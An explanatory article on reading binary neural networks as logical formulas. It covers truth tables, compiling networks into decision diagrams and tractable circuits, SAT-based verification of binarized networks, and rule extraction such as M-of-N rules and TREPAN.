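# Reading Neural Networks as Logical Formulas: Boolean Functions, Explanations and Belief Change

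## A network as a truth table, a formula and a set of inputs

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units, called neurons, that pass numbers to one another along weighted connections. Most networks work with real numbers, such as the brightness of a pixel. Some take only yes/no inputs and give only a yes/no answer. These compute a Boolean function, a rule that gives 0 or 1 for every combination of inputs. Propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", has a formula for every such function, so a formula can describe the network's behaviour exactly, however many weights the network has. Researchers use such descriptions to explain single decisions of a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into classes), to audit a classifier as a whole and, more recently, to treat training as a change of belief.

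The restriction to yes/no values is milder than it looks. Aravanis (2025), in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*, points out that any input data can be recoded in binary form, though this requires more inputs. For example, a pixel with 256 shades of grey becomes eight bits. *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks* (2024) observes that a network that maps numbers between 0 and 1 to a number between 0 and 1 also reduces to a Boolean function when its inputs and output take only the values 0 and 1.

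### A neuron with three inputs

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number, called the input's weight, and adds up the results. The simplest kind of neuron outputs 1, or "fires", if the sum reaches a fixed number called the threshold, and outputs 0 otherwise. An input counts towards firing if its weight is positive and against firing if its weight is negative. Many texts instead add a constant, the bias, to the sum and compare the total with zero, so a bias of −0.52 is equivalent to a threshold of 0.52.

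Take a neuron with three inputs, A, B and C, each of them 0 or 1, which fires when

1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52.

In logical terms, A, B and C are variables that can each be true (1) or false (0). For a loan applicant, A might mean having a steady income, B owning a house and C an earlier default, with an output of 1 meaning approval. A world is an assignment of true or false to every variable. Each world is therefore one possible input, and three variables allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of them. The table below is the neuron's truth table, with the weighted sum added. It lists inputs in the order ABC, so 100 is the world in which only A is true.

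| Input ABC | Weighted sum | Output | How many of A, B, not-C are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.00 | 0 | 1 |
| 001 | −1.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 0.95 | 1 | 2 |
| 011 | −0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.15 | 1 | 2 |
| 101 | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| 110 | 2.10 | 1 | 3 |
| 111 | 1.05 | 1 | 2 |

The neuron accepts four inputs, meaning that it outputs 1 on them: 100, 010, 110 and 111.

A formula for the neuron uses literals, which are variables or their negations (A, not-A), and joins them with "and" and "or". One way to find it is to look at the two values of C separately. When C is 0, the last term vanishes and the condition becomes 1.15A + 0.95B ≥ 0.52. Either weight clears 0.52 without help, so the neuron fires exactly when A or B is true. When C is 1, the sum starts 1.05 lower, and A and B have to supply 0.52 + 1.05 = 1.57 between them. Neither 1.15 nor 0.95 is enough, while their total, 2.10, is. The neuron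 now fires exactly when A and B are both true. Put together, the two cases give

(not-C and (A or B)) or (C and A and B).

This formula is true exactly when at least two of A, B and not-C are true. If C is false, not-C is true, so at least one of A and B must also be true. If C is true, both A and B must be true. The last column of the table confirms this, since the output is 1 exactly where the count is 2 or more. For the loan applicant, the rule requires at least two of a steady income, a house and a clean record. This rule isn't obvious from the three weights, and the slight differences between 1.15, 0.95 and 1.05 don't affect it.

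### Three forms of the same information

The truth table, the formula and the set of accepted worlds carry the same information, because each determines the other two. Collecting the rows with output 1 turns the table into the set {100, 010, 110, 111}, and writing 1 beside those worlds and 0 beside the rest restores the table. Evaluating the formula in each world also gives the table.

For the remaining step, from a table to a formula, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic* (2023) gives a recipe that always works. For each row with output 1, write down the conjunction (the "and") of all the variables that are true in that row and the negations of all those that are false; then join these conjunctions with "or". The example neuron yields

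(A and not-B and not-C) or (not-A and B and not-C) or (A and B and not-C) or (A and B and C).

Each conjunction is true in only one world, so the whole formula is true in exactly the four accepted worlds. The same method works for any truth table, so every Boolean function can be written as a formula using "and", "or" and "not", whatever network computes it.

This formula looks quite unlike the earlier one. Two formulas are equivalent when they are true in exactly the same worlds, and by that standard the following all express the same function as the neuron:

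- (not-C and (A or B)) or (C and A and B)
- (not-C and (A or B)) or (A and B)
- (A and B) or (A and not-C) or (B and not-C)

Infinitely many other formulas express the same function, since adding a double negation or repeating a part produces a new one. The formulas differ in length (the row-by-row formula contains twelve literals, the second in the list only five) and in how easily they can be used to answer questions. The third, for example, makes it easy to see the three pairs of facts that are each enough for acceptance. Other notations, such as decision diagrams, which test one variable at a time along branching paths, make other questions easier to answer.

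In Aravanis's general form of the correspondence, each input of the network has its own variable, which is true when that input is 1. The network outputs 1 exactly when the world matching its inputs satisfies the formula. The worlds that satisfy the formula also determine a belief set, a set of sentences closed under logical consequence.

The function does not determine the weights or the threshold. In the table, the highest sum among the rejected inputs is 0.10 and the lowest among the accepted ones is 0.95, so any threshold above 0.10 and up to 0.95 gives the same outputs. A neuron with different weights, which fires when A + B − C ≥ 1, also has the same truth table.

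A truth table for n inputs has 2^n rows, and the output in each row can be 0 or 1 independently of the others, so there are 2^(2^n) possible functions. That is 16 for two inputs, 256 for three, 65,536 for four and more than four billion for five. The tables soon become too long to write out. One of the networks that Aravanis trained tells handwritten zeros from ones in images of 10 by 10 black-or-white pixels, and its truth table has 2^100 rows, a 31-digit number. The training set held 30 images, but the trained network has a definite output for every row, including the overwhelming majority that don't resemble any digit.

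A single neuron cannot compute every one of these functions. The standard counterexample is "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of A and B is true. Suppose a neuron with weights a and b and threshold t computed it. The neuron must not fire on 00, so t is greater than 0. It must fire on 10 and 01, so a and b are each at least t. Then a + b is at least 2t, which is more than t, so the neuron also fires on 11, where it should not. A network can compute exclusive or if it has hidden neurons, which sit between the inputs and the output. Let one hidden neuron fire when A + B ≥ 1, which is "A or B", and another when A + B ≥ 2, which is "A and B". An output neuron that gives them the weights 1 and −1, with threshold 1, computes "(A or B) and not (A and B)".

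### Where in the network the Boolean function sits

Every neuron in the "exclusive or" network, including the hidden ones, has its own formula, and substituting the hidden formulas into the output formula gives the formula of the whole network. Most trained networks lack this property. We distinguish three classes of network because much of the use of a logical reading depends on whether the network has this property, and because the names in the literature are easy to confuse. All three classes are feed-forward, meaning that signals run from the inputs to the output without loops.

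Aravanis calls a network binary if its inputs and output are each 0 or 1. The output neuron produces a real number between 0 and 1, which a cut-off such as 0.5 turns into 0 (no) or 1 (yes). The computation in between is unrestricted, and weights and biases can take any value. A network with several outputs can be treated as several networks with one output each. In one of Aravanis's examples, a binary network learns "at least two of three inputs", which is the example neuron's function with C in place of not-C. Its 100 hidden neurons are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output the weighted sum when it is positive and 0 otherwise.

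The example neuron shows why hidden neurons of this type have no truth value. If we replace its threshold with a ReLU and add a separate output neuron that fires when the result is at least 0.52, the network still computes the same function. But the hidden ReLU takes six different values over the eight inputs: 0, 0.10, 0.95, 1.05, 1.15 and 2.10. Treating every value above 0 as "true" would give the wrong result on input 101, where the ReLU outputs 0.10 and the network still rejects. The output neuron uses the size of the value, which a true/false label discards. A binary network is therefore guaranteed to compute a Boolean function only at its output.

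In a step-activation network, every neuron outputs 0 or 1, but the weights can be any real numbers. Each neuron computes a Boolean function of the neurons that feed it and, by substitution, of the inputs. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (d'Avila Garcez and Odense, 2025) describes the usual reading of such neurons, in which each one stands for an atomic proposition that is true when the neuron outputs 1 and false when it outputs 0. The example neuron is a step-activation network with no hidden layer.

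Binarized neural networks, or BNNs, restrict the weights as well. In *Binarized Neural Networks* (2016), Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues trained networks whose weights and neuron outputs are all +1 or −1 when the network runs, mainly to save memory and power. The exceptions are the first layer's inputs, which can be 8-bit numbers, and the last layer's scores, which are not rounded to two values. The loss in accuracy was small on easy data. On the handwritten digits of the MNIST benchmark, one of their BNNs had a test error of 0.96%, against 0.94% for an ordinary network in the same comparison.

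In *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017) show why neither exception prevents a logical reading. They encode integer inputs as bits, and their output block returns the label with the highest score, so each label has its own yes/no function. Between input and output, each block of a BNN takes a vector of +1s and −1s, computes weighted sums with real-valued biases, rescales them (batch normalization) and keeps only their signs. The block's outputs are therefore +1s and −1s again, even though its intermediate values are real numbers.

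A small block from their paper shows how this reduces to logic. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, with weights 1 and −1 and a bias of −0.5, so the sum y is x1 − x2 − 0.5. With the given constants, the rescaled value z satisfies 2z = 0.12y + 0.212. For x1 = −1 and x2 = +1, y is −2.5 and z is −0.044, so the output is −1. For the other three inputs, y is −0.5 or 1.5, z is positive and the output is +1. If +1 means true and −1 means false, the block computes "x1 or not-x2", and the decimals are no longer needed. A BNN can also compute the example function of A, B and C. With the same coding, A + B − C is at least 0 exactly when two or more of A, B and not-C are true.

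| | Binary network | Step-activation network | BNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden neuron outputs | any real number | 0 or 1 | +1 or −1 |
| Weights | any real number | any real number | +1 or −1 |
| Boolean function exists | at the output only | at every neuron | at every hidden neuron, and for each output label |

Step-activation networks are also binary networks, and relabeling −1 as 0 turns a BNN with binary inputs into a step-activation network. However, not every binary network is a step-activation network, and not every step-activation network comes from a BNN in this way. A method that translates a network neuron by neuron works for step-activation networks and BNNs but fails for a binary network with ReLUs, while a method that looks only at inputs and outputs works for all three. The label "BNN" can also be ambiguous, and *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks*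 (2020) distinguishes strictly binarized networks, which consist of binary blocks up to the output layer, from partially binarized ones, which also contain layers such as ReLU. Neuron-by-neuron translation fails at those layers.

### McCulloch and Pitts

The idea of reading neurons as logical units is as old as the artificial neural network. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, started from the "all-or-none" character of nerve cells, which either fire or stay silent, and inferred that the activity of any neuron can stand for a proposition. They proved that every net without loops has a logical expression, found by the same repeated substitution as above, and that a net exists for every expression that is false when all its parts are false. Their neurons were stricter than the example neuron because a single active inhibitory input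 blocked firing, whereas the example neuron fires on 111 in spite of C. They also proved that this difference does not matter if more neurons are allowed. For instance, three of their neurons can compute the example function: one fires on A or B unless C blocks it, another fires on A and B, and a third fires when either of them does. They could also replace a net that learns with an equivalent fixed net, but added that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation".

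### From the formula to its uses

With three binary inputs, we can read the formula from a truth table of eight rows. With a hundred, the table is too large to write out, so how can we get a formula, exact or approximate, from the weights or from the network's outputs? What does the formula leave out, given that neurons with different weights and thresholds can share one truth table? And can we use the formula to justify a refusal to a loan applicant, or to find and correct a rule that the classifier should not follow?

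## Exact translation of a network into a logical circuit

A network with a hundred inputs may have only a few dozen neurons. Compilation exploits this small size by translating the network part by part into a formula or circuit with exactly the same Boolean function, without checking every combination of input values. The translation can take hours, but it is done only once per network. After that, it takes little computation to count the input combinations the network accepts or to check whether a particular input ever affects its output.

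*On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure for step-activation networks, in which every neuron outputs 0 or 1. The procedure turns each neuron into a small diagram, then connects the diagrams in the same way as the network connects its neurons. The result is correct but hard to query, so the last step converts it into a form that can be queried quickly.

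### From a neuron to a decision diagram

The usual target for translating a single neuron is an ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD), a kind of flow chart that tests one variable at a time. Each decision node tests a variable and has two outgoing arrows, one for the value 0 and one for 1. Every path tests the variables in the same order, though it may skip some, and ends at one of two final nodes that give the output. Several paths can lead to the same node, which keeps the diagram smaller than a full tree of tests.

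The example neuron has the same truth table as a neuron with whole-number weights that fires when A + B − C ≥ 1. To build an OBDD for this version in the order A, B, C, we track the partial sum, which starts at 0. After A it is 0 or 1, and after B it is 0, 1 or 2. The sum 1 can come from A alone or B alone, but these cases share one node because the output doesn't depend on how the sum was reached. If the sum is 0, the neuron never fires, and if the sum is 2, it always fires, so neither case needs a test of C. If the sum is 1, the neuron fires exactly when C is 0. The finished diagram has four decision nodes, whereas a full tree would have seven.

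| Node | Variable tested | Partial sum so far | If the variable is 0 | If the variable is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | go to node 2 | go to node 3 |
| 2 | B | 0 | output 0 | go to node 4 |
| 3 | B | 1 | go to node 4 | output 1 |
| 4 | C | 1 | output 1 | output 0 |

Input 101, for example, leads from node 1 to node 3, then to node 4 and to output 0.

*Proof Systems Based on Structured Circuits* (2026) notes that every Boolean function has one canonical OBDD for a given order of the variables. The original neuron, with weights 1.15, 0.95 and −1.05, must therefore have the same four nodes. Finding them takes more work because the partial sums after A and B are now all different: 0, 0.95, 1.15 and 2.10. Chan and Darwiche first presented an algorithm for this problem in 2003 and describe it in *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2012). It merges partial sums that lead to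 the same output for every setting of the remaining inputs. If the sum is at least 0.52 but less than 1.57 when only C is left, the neuron fires exactly when C is 0. Both 0.95 and 1.15 lie in this "equivalence interval", so they share a node.

The algorithm computes the intervals from the bottom of the diagram up. A partial sum belongs to a node's interval if, for each value of the variable tested there, the new sum falls in the next node's interval. For node 1 of the example, the interval runs from −0.43 up to, but not including, 0.42. We can add any constant in this range to the weighted sum without changing the function, which matches the range of thresholds found from the truth table.

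Chan and Darwiche designed the algorithm for naive Bayes classifiers, which add up the evidence each feature provides for or against a class and compare the total with a threshold. A neuron with 0/1 inputs does the same arithmetic, so Shi and colleagues could use the algorithm unchanged.

### How large a neuron's diagram can be

Two limits restrict the size of the diagram. After k tests there are at most 2^k different paths, and so at most 2^k nodes at that level. The n − k untested variables can add at most 2^(n−k) different amounts to the partial sum, so there are at most 2^(n−k) + 1 groups of partial sums that behave differently. The first limit is tighter near the top of the diagram and the second near the bottom. They are about equal halfway down, at roughly 2^(n/2), so the whole diagram has at most on the order of 2^(n/2) nodes. For a neuron with 40 inputs, that is about a million,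 while the truth table has about a trillion rows. With 256 inputs, however, 2^(n/2) is a 39-digit number.

The bound on the diagram's size is much better when the weights are whole numbers. Shi and colleagues show that the diagram then has on the order of nW nodes, where W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. This is because partial sums are also whole numbers, so only about W different values are possible at each level, however many paths lead there. For A + B − C ≥ 1, W is 4 and nW is 12.

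Decimal weights become whole numbers if we multiply them by a power of ten and drop the remaining digits. With two decimals, the example neuron becomes 115A + 95B − 105C ≥ 52, and W is 367. If we cut off the numbers after one decimal, we get 11A + 9B − 10C ≥ 5, which has the same truth table and a W of only 35. Each digit that we drop makes W about ten times smaller. But dropping too many changes the function. Cutting off all the decimals leaves A − C ≥ 0, which wrongly accepts 000. (Rounding to the nearest whole number happens to work here and gives A + B − C ≥ 1.)

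When weights have many digits, there is probably no translation method that is fast in every case. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) state in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* that compiling a naive Bayes classifier into an ordered decision diagram is NP-hard. A method that always did this quickly would also give fast methods for a large family of problems for which nobody has found one.

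Subset sum, one of these problems, shows why compilation is hard. The problem is to decide whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to exactly a target t. The numbers become the weights of a neuron, which gets one more input Y with weight 1 and a threshold of t + 1. Y can change the output only when the other inputs add up to exactly t, since any smaller sum stays below the threshold even with Y and any larger one reaches it without Y. The canonical OBDD contains a node for Y exactly when Y can change the output, so a fast compiler would also solve subset sum quickly. For the numbers 3, 5 and 9, Y appears in the diagram if the target is 12, because 3 + 9 = 12, but not if it is 11, because no combination adds up to 11. This is consistent with the bound of n times W, because subset sum is also easy when the numbers are small, and the hard cases have weights so large that W is enormous.

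### Wiring the neurons together

An OBDD node that tests X and leads to f when X is 1 and to g when X is 0 is equivalent to the small circuit "(X and f) or (not-X and g)". Replacing every node in a neuron's OBDD in this way gives a circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates for that neuron. Connecting the neurons' circuits layer by layer, by the same substitution as in the "exclusive or" network, gives a circuit for the whole network.

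Bertossi and León (2023), in *Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers*, work through a small BNN with three inputs, three hidden neurons and one output neuron. All four neurons have the same form as the example neuron:

- h1 is true when at least two of not-x1, not-x2 and x3 are true.
- h2 is true when at least two of not-x1, not-x2 and not-x3 are true.
- h3 is true when at least two of x1, x2 and x3 are true.
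- The output is true when at least two of h1, h2 and not-h3 are true.

Substituting the first three formulas into the last gives an expression that fills several lines, but it simplifies to "at most one of x1, x2 and x3 is true". h2 and not-h3 are equivalent, since at least two of the inputs are false exactly when fewer than two are true. These two votes are always the same, so they decide the result and h1 has no effect on the output, though this is not obvious from the wiring.

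The wired circuit therefore describes the network exactly, but it is not yet useful. Even deciding whether such a circuit ever outputs 1 is the satisfiability problem (SAT), which is NP-complete.

### Circuits that answer questions quickly

A tractable circuit avoids this difficulty through restrictions on its structure. *Tractable Boolean and Arithmetic Circuits* (Darwiche, 2022) surveys the main restrictions and the questions each makes fast to answer. All the restrictions start from circuits in which "not" applies only to input variables. Any circuit can be converted to this form while at most doubling its size.

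The first restriction is decomposability, which means that the parts of the circuit feeding into an "and" gate share no variables. Without it, each part may be satisfiable while the whole is not, as in "A and not-A". In a decomposable circuit, the parts cannot conflict, so an "and" gate can output 1 if each of its parts can. An "or" gate can output 1 if any of its parts can. A single pass from the inputs to the output therefore determines whether the circuit is satisfiable.

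Counting the accepted inputs requires two more properties, determinism and smoothness. Of the four combinations of A and B, two make A true and two make B true. Adding these counts gives 4 for "A or B" instead of the correct 3, because it counts the case where both are true twice. Determinism prevents this by requiring that at most one part of an "or" gate is true for any input. "A or (not-A and B)" expresses the same function and meets this condition. Smoothness requires the parts of an "or" gate to mention the same variables, so that their counts refer to the same set of combinations. A circuit can be made smooth by adding pieces that are always true, such as "B or not-B", which takes work at most quadratic in the circuit's size. We can then count by multiplying at "and" gates and adding at "or" gates.

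The OBDD of the example neuron has both decomposability and determinism, so we can count the inputs it accepts directly from the diagram. Node 4 accepts one of the two values of C. Node 3 accepts three combinations of B and C, one through node 4 and two with B equal to 1 and either value of C. Node 2 accepts one combination, so node 1 accepts 1 + 3 = 4 inputs, as in the truth table.

A sentential decision diagram, or SDD, uses stricter versions of both properties. A binary tree over the variables, the vtree, prescribes how each "and" gate splits them into two groups. Each "or" gate then distinguishes cases for the first group, exactly one of which is true for any input, and attaches to each case a condition on the second group. If the vtree separates A and B from C, the SDD of the example function has three cases:

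- If A and B are both true, accept.
- If exactly one of them is true, accept when C is false.
- If neither is true, reject.

These are the partial sums 2, 1 and 0 again. An OBDD is an SDD in which each branching tests a single variable. For some functions, the smallest SDD is exponentially smaller than the smallest OBDD.

| Circuit type | Properties | Question that becomes fast |
|---|---|---|
| DNNF (decomposable negation normal form) | decomposability | Does the network accept any input? |
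| d-DNNF | decomposability and determinism, plus smoothness | How many inputs does it accept? |
| SDD | stricter forms of both, following a vtree | For most settings of some variables, do most settings of the others lead to acceptance? (needs a suitable vtree) |
| OBDD | an SDD that tests one variable at a time in a fixed order | The same questions, and whether two networks with diagrams in the same order compute the same function |

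Shi and colleagues chose SDDs mainly because they are easy to combine. Negating an SDD takes time proportional to its size, and joining two SDDs with "and" or "or" takes time proportional to the product of their sizes. The two must follow compatible vtrees, a condition that *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) states for the wider class of structured circuits. Compilation starts with an SDD for each input variable, then goes through the wired circuit gate by gate, combining the SDDs as each gate requires. Each step is fast, but a long series of steps can still make the resulting SDD grow exponentially.

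### Handwritten digits and the precision of weights

Shi and colleagues tested the whole procedure in 2020 on handwritten digits from the USPS dataset, converted to black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels. Their network was convolutional, meaning that it applied the same small neuron, or filter, at many positions in the image. The first filter took 3 by 3 pixels at a time and produced a 7 by 7 grid of outputs, the second reduced this to 3 by 3, and a final neuron gave the decision. They trained the network with sigmoids, which are smooth versions of the step function, and then replaced the sigmoids with steps.

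The network that told 0 from 1 had an accuracy of 98.74%, and its SDD had 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges. The SDD is far smaller than the truth table of the same function, which has at least 10^77 rows. The size of an SDD was hard to predict from the network's architecture. Two networks for telling 1 from 2 differed only in their random seeds, but one had an SDD of 1,298 nodes and the other had one of 203. The researchers used such circuits to explain single decisions, construct images that fool a network, and compare the robustness of networks.

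The small filters helped because a first-layer neuron reads only nine pixels, so even its full truth table has only 512 rows. A neuron that reads all 256 pixels is far too large for the exact algorithm in the worst case. For this case, Shi and colleagues tested the method for whole-number weights. They trained a single neuron with 256 inputs to tell 0 from 1, repeated this with ten random seeds, and varied how many digits they kept in the weights. Average accuracy was about 97.8% with one digit and 98.6% with two. The OBDDs grew exponentially with the number of digits, and at five digits all ten runs ran out of memory. Averages over all 45 pairs of digit classes showed a similar pattern.

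Two digits are thus enough to classify these images well. But the accuracy was measured on test images, a tiny share of the 2^256 possible inputs, so it is weak evidence of how often the rounded neuron agrees with the original on the rest. The diagram is exact only for the rounded neuron, so its guarantees are sure to hold in practice only if the rounded neuron replaces the original.

### Leaving the network as constraints

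Compiling a network may not be worth the effort if there is only one question to answer about it. Instead, one can write the network as constraints and give them, along with the question, to a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy all the constraints. Most of this work concerns BNNs, because their neurons have an especially simple logical form.

In the example function, −C equals (not-C) − 1, so the condition A + B − C ≥ 1 becomes A + B + not-C ≥ 2. In general, if all weights are +1 or −1, a neuron outputs true exactly when at least k of its literals are true. The literals are the inputs with weight +1 and the negations of the inputs with weight −1, and k depends on the bias and the other constants.

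Narodytska and colleagues compute k for the earlier small block with inputs x1 and x2. Its constants reduce to the condition x1 − x2 ≥ −1.27. The left side is always a whole number, so they can round the right side up to −1 without changing any output. This gives k = 1 for the literals x1 and not-x2, which matches the earlier formula. Rounding the weights of an ordinary neuron, by contrast, can change its output.

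Standard SAT solvers accept only clauses, which are literals joined by "or". "At least two of A, B and not-C" needs three clauses: "A or B", "A or not-C" and "B or not-C". This direct method fails for larger neurons, since "at least 50 of 100" would need a clause for every group of 51 literals, or about 10^29 clauses.

Narodytska and colleagues instead use sequential counters, which introduce extra variables for running totals. The variable r(i, j) is true when at least j of the first i literals are true. This happens if j of the first i − 1 literals are true, or if j − 1 of them are true and literal i is also true. For the literals A, B and not-C, the final variable r(3, 2) is "(A and B) or (not-C and (A or B))", which is one of the formulas for the example neuron. The counter follows the same partial sums as the decision diagram and needs about n times k extra variables.

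Even so, the lists of clauses become long. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) note that a BNN with a few hundred neurons can easily lead to millions of variables and clauses. Some solvers therefore handle neurons natively, which means that they store each neuron as a single constraint. Jia and Rinard introduced this approach for BNNs in their solver MiniSatCS, the subject of *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020). The solver of Yang and colleagues keeps two counters for each neuron, one for the literals that are already true and one for those that have no value yet. Four rules then do the work of the clauses:

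- If at least k literals are true, the output must be true.
- If the true and undecided literals together number fewer than k, the output must be false.
- If the output is true and the true and undecided literals together number exactly k, all the undecided ones must be true.
- If the output is false and k − 1 literals are true, all the undecided ones must be false.

Suppose the example neuron outputs 0 and A is true. One literal is then true and k is 2, so by the last rule B and not-C are both false. The input must be 101, which is the only rejected input with A true.

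Yang and colleagues compared three solvers on 125 questions about the robustness of BNNs. For every question, the correct answer was that the kind of input being sought does not exist. Each solver had 500 seconds per question and had to produce a proof. The native solver answered all 125, a solver that works with linear inequalities answered 123, and a leading solver for clauses answered 77. Native handling thus clearly improves on clauses, but linear inequalities preserve most of the advantage.

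A solver looks for one input with a given property. It does not produce a circuit that we can use to count the accepted inputs or answer later questions faster. Shi and colleagues describe this as a trade-off. Solvers can handle larger networks because finding an input is an easier type of problem than counting inputs, while compilation allows more kinds of analysis.

### How large a network exact methods can handle

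The difficulty in translating a BNN lies in combining its neurons rather than in translating each one, and it can arise even in small networks. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) shows that the OBDD of "at least k of n" is a grid with k rows and n − k + 1 columns. For two of three, this gives the four nodes of the example neuron.

Bertossi and León compiled a BNN with 13 inputs, 13 hidden neurons and one output neuron that predicts whether house prices in a Californian neighbourhood are above average. They simplified the formulas with a SAT solver at every stage instead of using sequential counters, because eliminating the counters' extra variables later could have destroyed determinism. This process took 1.3 hours and produced 2,391 clauses. Converting the clauses into an SDD and then into a smooth, deterministic and decomposable circuit took less than a second.

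The final circuit had 18,671 nodes, more than twice the 8,192 rows of the truth table, so compilation did not compress the function. The circuit was still useful because fast algorithms exist for circuits of this type. Computing exact scores for each feature's contribution to the decision on 100 inputs took 4.2 minutes with the circuit and 7.7 hours with the network.

Zhang and colleagues' tool BDD4BNN can translate much larger networks because it builds OBDDs for only a chosen region of inputs, such as all images that differ from a given one in at most a few pixels. It handled BNNs with up to 784 inputs, 200 hidden neurons and four internal blocks. An earlier method, which learned the diagram by querying the network, had managed 64 inputs and five hidden neurons.

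| Approach | Inputs covered | Largest networks reported |
|---|---|---|
| SDD of a convolutional network (Shi and colleagues) | all | 256 inputs, with small filters |
| Circuit of a fully connected BNN (Bertossi and León) | all | 13 inputs, 13 hidden neurons |
| OBDDs for a BNN (Zhang and colleagues) | a chosen region | 784 inputs, 200 hidden neurons |
| Clauses for a solver (as Yang and colleagues describe them) | one question at a time | hundreds of neurons, a few layers |
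| Native constraints (as Yang and colleagues describe them) | one question at a time | thousands of neurons |

The limits had not moved much by 2025 and 2026. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) still cites Shi and colleagues for compiling networks with hundreds of inputs, and in 2025 Yang and colleagues called the BNNs that existing solver-based methods could analyse "toy-sized". The general tools are also familiar. The experiments in *d-DNNF Modulo Theories* (2026) use D4 for d-DNNFs, CUDD for OBDDs, which BDD4BNN also uses, and PySDD for SDDs, which Bertossi and León also used.

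A theoretical result in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) helps explain why size alone is a poor guide. Computing the same kind of exact feature scores for BNNs is hard even when the network has few layers, but it takes only polynomial time if the number of neurons per layer stays below a fixed limit, and is easier still if each neuron also has few connections. These scores are easy to compute on a smooth, deterministic and decomposable circuit, so a fast compiler for all shallow BNNs would make the hard cases easy too. Such a compiler is therefore unlikely to exist. Narrow, sparse networks are better candidates for compilation, and the small filters of the digit network fit this pattern. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025) avoids translating neurons altogether by using networks that consist of logic gates from the start.

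## Approximate rules, and networks built from logic gates

Exact compilation works only for small or narrow networks, and the result can be too long to read. Rule extraction produces approximate rules instead. According to the review *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (2016), it aims to describe a trained network in a way that people can understand and that closely approximates the network's predictions. Decompositional methods work through the weights neuron by neuron, while pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and use only its outputs.

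### Fidelity and exact equivalence

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which a rule gives the same output as the network. It differs from accuracy, which is the share of inputs on which the output is correct, because a rule with perfect fidelity also copies the network's mistakes.

A fidelity figure depends on which inputs we count. Suppose we summarize the example neuron as "(A or B) and not-C", which approves anyone with no earlier default who has an income or a house. This rule disagrees with the neuron only on 111, which the neuron accepts. If all eight inputs count equally, the fidelity is 7/8, or 87.5%. If only 1% of real applicants have an income, a house and a default, the fidelity on real data is 99%. A test set with no such applicant gives 100%. The rule is still not equivalent to the neuron, since equivalence requires agreement on every input. Most published figures measure fidelity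 on data.

### Searching a neuron's weights

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, worked with networks built from rules in biology textbooks and then trained on examples. They assumed that every neuron in the trained network outputs a value close to 0 or 1, so it acts as a yes/no rule.

The baseline method, SUBSET, looks for sets of positively weighted inputs that together exceed the threshold, and then for the smallest groups of negatively weighted inputs that would cancel each set's effect. In the example neuron, A supplies 1.15, but C would bring the sum down to 0.10, which gives the rule "A and not-C". Likewise, B gives "B and not-C". A and B together supply 2.10 and still exceed the threshold if C is true, which gives "A and B". These three rules describe the neuron exactly, but the method doesn't scale. A neuron that fires when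 at least 10 of 20 equally weighted inputs are active needs 184,756 such rules.

The phrase "at least 10 of these 20" says the same in one line. Rules of this form are called M-of-N rules, and Towell and Shavlik's main algorithm finds them in six steps:

1. Group connections with similar weights.
2. Replace each weight with the average of its group.
3. Remove groups that cannot change the neuron's output, and groups that no training example needs.
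4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the thresholds.
5. Write each neuron as a rule with the remaining weights and the new threshold.
6. Where possible, replace the weights with a count.

To apply this to the example neuron, we first rewrite its condition using not-C instead of C: 1.15A + 0.95B + 1.05(not-C) ≥ 1.57. The three weights are close enough to form one group, with an average of 1.05. One true literal contributes 1.05, which is below the threshold of 1.57, and two contribute 2.10, which is above it, so the rule is "2 of {A, B, not-C}".

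Towell and Shavlik illustrate the third step with a neuron that has three weights of about 6.1 and four of about 1.1. If the threshold is 11, for instance, one large input and all four small ones reach only 10.5, while two large inputs alone reach 12.2. The small inputs therefore never affect the result, so the rule becomes "2 of the 3 large inputs".

They tested the methods on two DNA tasks, recognizing promoters (where the reading of a gene begins) and finding splice junctions (where cells cut out superfluous DNA). On the training examples, the M-of-N rules agreed with the network 99% of the time for promoters and 93% for splice junctions, compared with 87% and 86% for SUBSET. But when the network was wrong, the M-of-N rules agreed with it only 10% and 31% of the time, so they were a poor guide to its mistakes, which are often what an auditor wants to find.

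The neurons in most modern networks have outputs that are not close to 0 or 1. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) applies M-of-N rules to them by choosing a splitting value for each neuron and counting any output above it as true. This can introduce errors, as it did in the ReLU version of the example neuron.

### Growing a decision tree from the network's answers

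In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree from the network's classifications of inputs, without using its weights. An ordinary tree-learning algorithm has fewer examples to work with as it moves down the tree, but TREPAN can always generate more. It draws each feature at random according to the frequencies in the training data, keeps only examples that meet the conditions of the current branch, and uses the network to label them.

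At each step, TREPAN expands the node where the tree's fidelity to the network could improve most. It calculates this possible gain by multiplying the estimated share of inputs that reach the node by the share of those on which the tree and network disagree. It then considers at least 1,000 inputs and picks the best test of a single feature. It tries to improve this test by adding conditions one at a time, either keeping the number that must be met or raising it by one.

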